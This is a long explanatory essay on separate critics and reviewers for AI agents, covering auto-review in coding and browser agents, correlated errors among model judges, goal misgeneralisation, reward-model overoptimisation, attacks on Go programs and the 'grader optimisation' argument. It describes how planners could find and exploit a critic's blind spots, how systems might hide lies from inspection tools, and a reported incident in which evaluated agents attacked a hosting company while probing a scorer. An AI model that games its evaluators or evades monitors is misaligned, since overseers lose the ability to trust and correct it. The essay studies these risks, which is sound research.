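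The 70% figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans these judges would catch, because Wang and colleagues chose pairs that were hard to tell apart, and many of the worse trajectories were wasteful or incomplete rather than dangerous. The correct answers came mainly from a panel of three language models. People checked 291 of the pairs and agreed with one another well, but the answers for other pairs may contain mistakes that the panel and the judges share.

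Plan review may be harder in one respect, because Herd's reviewer would have to predict the results of the agent's actions, whereas the judges in this test could read them.

### What developers report

Google's Chrome browser agent includes a separate reviewer, the "User Alignment Critic", which checks each action after the planner proposes it (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). If the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal, the critic vetoes it and returns the reason to the planner, which can then try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. The critic receives only a summary of the proposed action, without the content of web pages, because a malicious page could contain text meant to mislead it. Parker gives no figures for the critic's accuracy.

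OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. Codex takes most of its actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports typical numbers from the company's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In a test with artificial examples of agents going beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer caught 90.3%.

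Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the two roles apart because the main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

Anthropic's figures show how much a reviewer's errors depend on where developers set the threshold. Its reviewer runs a quick yes-or-no check, then a more careful check on anything the first one flags. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. The set contained only 52 harmful actions, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer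 had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

People may catch far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic reviewer does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while they worked on a coding task. At one point, the experimenters replaced the text of a command with something clearly dangerous. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

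These are companies' reports about their own products. They also mostly concern single actions that break a fairly clear rule, which is probably why the reviewers do better here than the judges in Wang and colleagues' test. A plan can do harm without containing any such action. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

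### Shared blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an easy way to catch more harmful plans, because the agent can drop any plan that either reviewer rejects. If each reviewer misses 5% of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful plans will get past both. The second reviewer will also cause more false alarms.

Suppose two reviewers both miss the same 4% of harmful plans, perhaps because neither has learned about a certain kind of damage. Each also misses another 1% of harmful plans, independently of the other. Together they miss about 4.01%, so adding the second reviewer cuts the misses only from 5% to about 4%. If all their misses were independent, it would cut them to 0.25%.

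A fresh instance of the same model is independent of the planner's earlier reasoning but has exactly the same training. Herd suggests also using different language models, but this may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies.

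Hossain and colleagues measured the same thing in judges, using the correlation between their errors, ρ. A value of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always fail together. Among ten judges built from five smaller open models, the average was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

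The three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of harmful plans, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss a fraction m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 5%, the measured correlations would have the following effect.

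| Correlation of errors | Harmful plans missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
| 0.21 (smaller open models) | 1.2% |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 2.9% |
| 0.79 (the 4% blind spot above) | 4.0% |

The last two correlations from real models come from comparisons of answers, so the correlation for harmful plans could be higher or lower. Wrong labels may also account for part of the 0.56. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference to the results for the ten smaller judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. The leading models were wrong on only about 8%, so a few bad labels would make up a much larger share of their apparent errors.

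The scoring criteria can also lead different models to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, applied written scoring criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used more compute. The results did not show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, conventions that the criteria left unstated or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct scores. If the criteria leave out something important, a different model may miss it too.

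The reviewer can also miss the same mistakes as the planner. Kim and colleagues found that language-model judges gave less accurate models too much credit, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models that behave like them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. This could affect systems in use today. At OpenAI, for example, the same Codex model writes and reviews code (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

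Mixing very different judges can make their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models were much less accurate. On the RewardBench pairs, a majority vote of six leading models and five smaller ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68%.

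Anthropic's experiment with testers shows the same trade-off with human reviewers. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If the two sets of errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, which is close to the actual 110. The testers' mistakes were thus largely unrelated to the model's, but they made so many that adding a human check would have cut the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%.

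## Why a separate critic might be less fragile than trained-in goals

A reviewer that misses one dangerous command in ten is far from safe. But supporters of separate critics think that putting goals in a critic is still less likely to go wrong than training them into a whole network, so their case depends partly on how badly direct training fails.

### How trained-in goals go wrong

The best-known evidence comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. The agents' only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the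 coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same amount in training, so the agent had no reason to learn one rather than the other. The researchers expect agents to adopt a substitute goal like "go right" when it is easier to learn than the real one, for example because it gives more frequent signs of progress.

They found similar failures in other games. When an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys, and it trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When later levels had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen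 that showed the keys it was carrying.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation to exclude plain incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be under a policy with no goal. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward but a goal explains its path better than the absence of one. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when it went straight to where the goal used to be, and 7% when it started from a new square and got stuck.

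Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that learned to go for the coin by practising on test levels without any reward. Developers could make these changes because they knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. With a goal like human welfare, they would have to guess which coincidences in the training data matter.

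*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens when developers train an agent on one goal and then on another. The agents learned to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a small maze, and most then trained on a second object. The researchers tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

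What an agent learned to value in the first stage usually survived the second, even when it no longer brought any reward. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring, for example, would value red strongly but would value rings much less than if the cross had been another colour. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, so developers may get better at foreseeing such failures. So far the model has worked only in toy mazes.

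The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Ngo and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on human feedback matched their answers to the supervisor's stated views, regardless of the truth. Brown and Young cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which further training on new objectives led to unexpected and often worrying behaviour. In all these cases a model learned something its developers didn't intend, but it's less clear whether that was a goal, as it seemed to be for the CoinRun agent, or only a bad habit.

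Direct training also works much of the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's moves, much as the unneeded keys did in the game with chests. OpenAI's reviewer also refused very few of its coding agent's actions. The reviewer can refuse only what it notices, but so few refusals don't suggest an agent that constantly tries to do the wrong thing. The case for a separate critic therefore depends mostly on rare or unfamiliar situations.

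### Five arguments and three kinds of critic

Supporters give five main arguments for a separate critic. Few apply equally to a critic that learns from a hand-coded reward, a critic that developers edit, and a separate model that reviews plans.

| Argument | Hand-coded reward | Edited critic | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic is a smaller target than a whole network | Partly: the rule is short, but the critic may learn the wrong thing from it | Yes, if the critic makes the decisions | Partly: it can block plans but doesn't set the planner's aims |
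| Selecting a known concept is safer than teaching one by reward | No: the rule comes before the concepts | Yes, if developers can find the concept | Yes, if its instructions are in words |
| Developers can inspect and change it later | The rule, yes; the learned values, only with more training | Yes | Yes |
| Judging a plan is easier than making one | Only where a rule can recognise success | Partly: it relies on the world model's predictions | Yes, if it knows as much as the planner |
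| The alignment tax is low | Unclear: nobody knows what rule to write | Little computing, but a lot of research | Extra computing for each plan |

### A smaller target

In *Steering subsystems: capabilities, agency, and alignment*, Herd argues that aligning the part that directs a system is "somewhat simpler" than aligning the whole system. Suppose a network has 5 million weights and passes 512 numbers to a critic made up of a single set of output connections. The critic has 513 weights, one for each number and one constant. Developers could set these directly, whereas training goals into the network would adjust all 5 million weights and leave the developers to find out what had changed.

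An experiment in CoinRun gives this argument some support. The agent's critic helped to train the actor but didn't choose moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different goals. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, whereas the actor had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value peaked just before the wall. They point out that such a mismatch could produce the wrong behaviour even if the critic's values were correct. A planner that consulted the critic before every move would avoid the mismatch and would have stopped at the wall.

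Letting the critic choose the moves would have removed the actor's error, but the agent would still have missed the coin because the critic had misgeneralised too. The researchers compared the critic's output for 950 images from different parts of the levels, some with a coin and some without, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is also a warning about hand-coded rewards, since CoinRun's reward rule was short and correct and the critic still learned the wrong thing from it.

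Better planning may make a critic's error worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that predicts the results of its plans and scores them with a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

The critic is also a useful target only if it governs what the system does. Herd says that language models and most reinforcement learning agents have no steering subsystem in his sense, though he accepts that a network might learn to imitate one without being designed to. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary trained policies can learn to plan internally. So a planner might develop its own goals, and the critic would only choose among proposals that pursue them. The problem is worse for a reviewing model that can only block plans. Some opponents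 of the approach, notably the alignment researcher Alex Turner, would put the values in the agent itself.

### Selecting a goal the system already understands

Herd calls his general approach "goals selected from learned knowledge". To explain its appeal, he imagines trying to teach an alien what "kindness" means without a common language. You could show the alien many examples of people helping each other and animals. It might understand, or it might think you meant something like charity, and disapprove. If you could read the alien's mind, you could wait until it thought about kindness and then signal that this was what you meant. It would be easier still if the alien knew some of your language, because you could use the word and explain it.

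Training by reward is like relying on the examples alone. Editing a critic is closer to reading the alien's mind, and giving an agent written goals is like talking to the alien.

Herd expects a system to form better concepts by predicting what it will observe than by pursuing reward, because prediction gives it more information. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, the agent sees an image of 128 by 128 pixels, each with three colour values. A network that predicted the next image could compare its prediction with 49,152 numbers at every step. The reward is one number, which is −0.1 at every step until the agent reaches the object. The agent has to work out from this reward whether shape, colour or something else matters.

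Herd agrees with Wentworth that selecting a goal removes the worry that training will produce a hidden one. He accepts that the chosen concept may still fail in new situations, but he considers this problem easier to deal with because developers have better concepts to choose from, especially in systems that understand language. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, which helps language carry over to unfamiliar cases. Even so, he wouldn't trust current language models to understand "human flourishing" in every context. He has more confidence in their understanding of a goal such as making sure a particular team can shut them down for adjustments.

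A commenter on Herd's post suggested that reward training may already select goals in this way. A language model learns many kinds of behaviour from text, and human feedback may mostly make it favour one of them. Or, if reward strengthens whatever habits the network learns first, the result depends on which habits it learns most easily. The commenter thought both ideas needed caveats. If the commenter is right about feedback, Herd's approach has less of an advantage for language models than for agents that learn everything from reward. It would still let developers specify the concept directly instead of leaving the model to infer it from examples.

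The agent also has to learn the concept before anyone can select it. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the CoinRun image raised the critic's value, and the end wall raised it at least as much as the coin did. An agent that has always seen the two together may have no separate pattern for the coin. To learn one, it would probably need the same varied levels that improved direct training.

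How much a separate critic helps depends on how developers build it. A model that judges plans against written goals uses concepts it already has, but a reward model trained on people's comparisons has to infer what they want from examples, so it can misgeneralise just as a directly trained agent can.

### Looking inside and making changes

The CoinRun experiment also shows why a separate critic could be easier to inspect. The critic outputs one number for each image, so the researchers could compare images with and without a coin and see that its values did not depend on the coin. They had to watch the actor play in altered levels to find out what it had learned. Developers who found such a mistake in an edited critic or a reviewing model could correct it without retraining the planner.

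A hand-coded rule is easy to read, but changing it takes effect only through further learning. Brown and Young's results suggest that some of the old values might survive, although they tested the agents' choices, not the agents' critics.

Herd expects developers to need to be able to change the system for a long time. They can't fully know what a network's concepts mean, so he thinks they will try to keep direct control rather than trust a goal set once. He likes the goal "do what I mean, and check with me" partly because it is simpler to identify and lets people correct mistakes.

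Inspection finds only the mistakes that people think to look for, and a capable system may make those mistakes harder to find. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a system that knows how its supervisors work could learn which lies their tools detect and tell only lies the tools miss.

Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture raised related worries in a Slack discussion with Paul Christiano in December 2022. If developers penalise a network for representing a forbidden thought in one pattern, it may learn to represent the thought in another. A system with internet access could also keep notes outside its own weights, where tools for inspecting the network wouldn't find them. In a system with a separate critic, part of a plan might then never reach the critic.

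Christiano thought researchers could study such problems in advance by training a weaker AI not to think about something and seeing whether it learned to think about it anyway. He saw no reason why the ability to evade inspection should first appear just when systems became dangerous. Alfour expected that methods that worked in the laboratory would fail in the real world, and that researchers wouldn't have enough time between the first sign of trouble and a catastrophe. Which of them is right matters a great deal for an edited critic, because developers have to inspect the system before they can edit it.

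### Judging a plan and making one

Recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. A program can quickly check a proof that took a mathematician years to find. If the same is true of plans in general, a critic could supervise a planner that is better at inventing plans than the critic is.

The evidence is strongest where each step has a clear right answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for models that score individual reasoning steps comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence doesn't show that such models would notice an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Language-model judges were also much less reliable on long records of agents' work than on single answers.

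Judging a plan may also require many of the planner's own skills. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and use a separate estimator to reject bad ones. The estimator can reduce goal misgeneralisation, which is some support for a separate critic. But to judge a target, it has to work out whether and how the agent can reach it, and it mostly evaluates whether targets are feasible rather than whether they are good.

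Christiano and Alfour disagreed about whether a supervising AI would keep up as a planning AI improved. Christiano described a simple scheme in which people evaluate a random sample of the planner's decisions, using a supervising AI to improve their evaluations. If the evaluations are good enough, every action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection gets a low reward. Training then favours a planner that tries to do good things. He thought the scheme might fail mainly because the evaluations weren't good enough, or because the planner behaved well only until it had a chance to pursue its own aims.

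Alfour answered with a thought experiment:

1. The supervisor and the people using it can judge plans that take up to a day.
2. The planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length.
3. The planner becomes able to plan years ahead.
4. It proposes a plan that will do harm years later, and the supervisor and the people approve it.

Christiano said the story left out how the planner acquired its new ability. It might learn to reason better, or learn a method that works for many steps as well as for a few. Whatever the explanation, he saw no reason why the supervisor wouldn't improve in the same way.

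In Christiano's scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two sets of outputs from one network, and both learn from the same data. The planner earns reward when people, helped by the supervisor, expect its plans to have good consequences. The supervisor earns reward when people judge its answers to be accurate, such as a prediction of how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature. Training should correct any systematic overconfidence in the supervisor. Christiano wanted its answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs, though he didn't expect perfect predictions.

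Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by acting, for example by trying ten teaching techniques it found online and discovering that only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same ten attempts. His research dealt with a narrower problem, in which the planner understands what a plan will do but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

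Alfour then worried that the planner would become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs, in which its own beliefs would matter less and less. Christiano called this a "buck-passing" problem: one AI is hard to align because it will build or join another that is hard to align, which leaves unexplained why any of them is hard to align. They ran out of time before settling it.

Christiano made the stronger argument about new abilities, because Alfour never described one that would help a planner but not a supervisor. But Christiano's argument depends on the supervisor having the same knowledge as the planner, and many reviewers in use today don't. Google's browser critic, for instance, receives only a summary of each action, which limits what it can judge. Sharing a network with the planner would give the supervisor more knowledge, but also more of the planner's blind spots.

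The scheme also needs people who can recognise an accurate answer. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a simulated claw that people trained to grab a ball by rating its attempts. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so it appeared to be holding the ball. People could find this mistake by looking from another angle, but nobody could check in time whether a supervisor was right about a plan whose effects take years.

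Christiano's supervisor helps to train the planner, whereas Herd's reviewer only decides whether a plan goes ahead. They can still have to make much the same judgement, because in the version Christiano usually had in mind, the supervisor assesses each action before anyone sees the result, as Herd's reviewer would have to do.

### The dispute over the alignment tax

Most developers may adopt an alignment method without laws or agreements between competitors if it takes little extra work or computing. Herd thinks Byrnes's plan for editing a critic and his own plan for internal review both meet this condition. Every capable reinforcement learning system he knows of already has some form of critic, and a critic adds little computing when it shares a network with the actor. Language-model agents need to check their plans anyway. Herd wasn't relying on ease of adoption alone, and he still put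 the chance of disaster at very roughly 50%.

One reader told Herd that Byrnes's design has very high alignment taxes and fails once an AI can repeatedly improve itself. The reader argued that if the AI could predict exactly what a more capable successor would do, it wouldn't need to build one. If it tests the successor instead, the successor may do well on the tests without sharing its goals. The reader expected control to last for one round of improvement, or perhaps two. The reader's small example was AutoGPT, an early language-model agent that starts new processes to handle parts of a task. The reader said these subtasks never match the original task perfectly.

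Herd agreed that every successor would pose the alignment problem again and that some drift in values was inevitable. He expected an AI to try to preserve its main goal, and to get better at this as it became more capable. He would still want people closely involved in designing the successor to a system near human ability. The reader was sure that he was underestimating the drift, but neither had measurements.

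Even a moderate risk of losing the main goal in each redesign would add up. If each redesign had a 95% chance of preserving the goal, and the chances were independent, the goal would survive ten redesigns only about 60% of the time. Developers who wanted better odds might have to repeat the work of finding the concept and checking the critic after each redesign.

Herd estimates a cost near zero, but he also counts critics that don't make decisions. He says most reinforcement learning agents use their critics only in training. To give the critic control, developers would have to add look-ahead, which can be slow, and pay for the research needed to find the right concept. Internal review avoids that research but needs extra calls to a language model for every important plan. A hand-coded reward might take almost no computation to run, but Byrnes is still looking for one that would work.

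It is also uncertain how large a tax developers would accept. Christiano predicted that AI companies would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, and doubted that much of it would pay for useful work. A critic that took up a tenth of a company's total investment would fall within Christiano's range but cost at least twice what Alfour expected the company to spend on all its alignment work.

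## When the planner finds the critic's mistakes

A critic that scores most plans accurately can still give a bad plan the highest score. The system acts on the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the critic overrates it. The more plans the planner offers, the more chances the critic has to overrate one. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Opponents of separate critics mainly object that this problem will become much worse as planners become more powerful.

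### Choosing the best also selects for error

Suppose each plan has a true value, V, and the critic's score, S, is that value plus an error, E:

S = V + E

Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to 0 across all plans, but the top-scoring plan tends to have a positive error. Since V and E vary equally, each accounts for half of any score on average, so a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

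The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best-scoring of ten plans scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2 on average. Half of that is error, so the plan's true value averages about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the highest draw averages 3.24, so the top score averages about 4.6 and the true value about 2.3.

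The critic overrates the chosen plan by 1.1 with ten plans and by 2.3 with 1,000, but the system still gets a better plan by searching more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for how much of a score is real:

real share = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(E)]

Var stands for variance. If the standard deviation of the critic's errors were half that of the plans' true values, the real share would be 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%. Developers could multiply every score by this share to remove the exaggeration, but the same plan would still rank first. They would also need to know how the errors are spread, and a wide search tends to find plans for which they have misjudged this.

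### One plan in ten thousand

Real critics may also make a few enormous errors. Suppose the critic gives the top score to one plan in 10,000 that would have a value of −100 if acted on. All other plans are as before, and the planner draws plans at random.

| Plans considered | Average true value if no plan fools the critic | Chance of meeting a plan that does | Average result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
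| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% | −62 |

With these numbers, the system does best when it considers about 30 plans. If the plans that fool the critic were merely useless, with a value of 0, a system that considered 10,000 plans would still average 1.0. The outcome therefore depends much more on how common and how harmful the worst errors are than on the critic's usual accuracy. Developers could overlook these errors, since a test on 1,000 random plans would miss them about 90% of the time.

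A planner that looks for high scores can find a plan that fools the critic much faster than random sampling. Suppose a plan fools the critic only if it gets 13 particular yes-or-no choices right. A random plan does so once in 8,192 attempts. But if each right choice raises the score a little, a planner that changes one choice at a time and keeps every change that helps needs only 13 trials. If the score rises only when all 13 choices are right, the planner has no advantage over random sampling unless it understands how the critic works.

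### Measuring the effect in reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimises hard against a learned critic. Testing this with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true values and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against these smaller models.

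They did this in two ways, by choosing the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far the optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the system's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they move away. For the best of n answers it is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, R, followed these formulas:

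- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation worsens them. Both depend on the smaller reward model and its training data. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. In the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, where R is 1.25. At 60,000 answers, R has fallen to 1.16.

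The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, so it does more than fit existing data.

Bell-curve errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because they only make the improvement smaller than the critic predicts, as the table's second column shows. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or something else is going wrong as well.

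Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the critic more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the critic's score exceeded the gold score by almost the same amount. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable planner automatically does more damage, but neither model was reasoning about how the critic made its decisions.

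Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and K is the limit on the KL divergence, they find that the improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

More optimisation brings more improvement while the amount of optimisation, K, is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Above that, only more comparisons help, and further optimisation risks making the results worse. To double the useful amount of optimisation, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000, which would increase the improvement by only about 41%.

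The formula comes from a mathematical model in which a system chooses among random draws from a bell curve, using noisy comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, critics of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

Both studies measured a mild, gradual loss of quality in a language model's answers. But these systems could only write text, and another model, which may have had its own blind spots, judged the answers' true quality. Aouad and colleagues also assume that the values of plans follow a bell curve, which rules out one plan in 10,000 being catastrophic. They cite a related 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimises over a very large space of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

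### Attacks on Go programs

Go is a good place to look for rare errors, because its best programs have played millions of games and the rules determine who won. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a policy, a critic and tree search much as AlphaZero does. In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It steered the game into unusual positions in which KataGo did not detect that a large group of its stones was in danger. Human players learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy.

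Members of the team later tried to defend KataGo. They trained it on positions from the attack, ran repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents learned to beat every defence.

Serious errors can therefore remain in a superhuman system, and fixing the known ones may leave others. But the Go programs faced a hostile opponent. KataGo's own planner had no reason to look for positions that its critic misjudged, since it would lose the game by entering one. Whether a planner has such a reason depends on its goal.

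### Turner's two children

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that some alignment proposals give the planner this reason. He calls the critic a "grader" and uses "grader optimisation" for a system whose main or only aim is to get a high evaluation from the grader. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the planner to find the plans that the grader rates highest. If the training works perfectly, the planner's goal is to get high ratings, and it pursues diamonds only as a means to that goal.

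Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this version of the son the "value-child". Or she could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this version the "evaluation-child".

While the boy knows less than his mother, the value-child and the evaluation-child act much the same. As the evaluation-child gets better at predicting her judgements, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans higher if they involve him. So he spends a little less time working and a little more near the gym teacher. Much later, when he is far more intelligent than she is, he discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head by 63 degrees would produce a rating of 10 million,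 whereas a good day at school gets an 8 or a 9. The value-child has no use for the symbols because they wouldn't help him work hard.

The boy consults only his own model of his mother and never has to break into anything or alter the grader. The flaw is in how she would judge. Making her judgement more sophisticated might not help, because a clever enough argument can still mislead a person.

Turner also objects that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, with the planner looking for ways to fool the grader and the grader trying not to be fooled. He compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. He sees further evidence against the design in the fact that simple goals don't seem to make the problem easier. A grader for petting dogs or planting flowers would have to withstand a superintelligent planner, just as a grader for human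 welfare would.

He put the probability that nobody will train a grader secure against a planner of similar intelligence at about 95%, and at about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner. These are personal estimates, but a mathematical result also suggests that such a grader would be hard to build. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that if optimising a substitute reward can never reduce the true reward, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order, apart from trivial cases. A critic that can never mislead a planner would therefore have to be almost perfect.

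The argument also weakens the hope that judging a plan is easier than making one. Judging may be easier when the proposal is honest, but that is much less likely when the proposer knows how the judge thinks and has designed the proposal to pass.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the evaluation's scorer, rather than to steal the answers. The evaluation did not test a planner with a separate critic, but the finding makes the evaluation-child harder to dismiss as a purely imaginary worry.

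### An agent that holds the values itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets may reach for one when they see it, plan to buy some when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value sweets. Turner says such values don't have to be perfect, because no part of the person searches for the situation that activates them most strongly.

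He adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would try to avoid being fooled. An AI that wants diamonds can predict that searching for plans that merely look full of diamonds would leave it with fewer real ones, so it would work on improving its manufacturing methods instead. It could still overrate a plan by accident, but it would count that as a mistake, whereas an evaluation-child would count it as a success.

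Turner objects to only some uses of a critic. If he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he isn't a grader optimiser, because his goal is to have fun. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun, whether or not it was. He also doesn't count using a grader to give rewards in training as grader optimisation, since a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily come to care about them.

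He even wrote some rough code for a diamond-making agent, and it contains something very like a critic:

1. Start with an empty plan.
2. Generate five possible changes to it.
3. Predict the consequences of each change in turn.
4. Accept a change if the agent's diamond value responds more strongly to the new consequences than to the old ones.
5. Repeat until no change improves the plan, then act.

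### Do directly held values avoid the problem?

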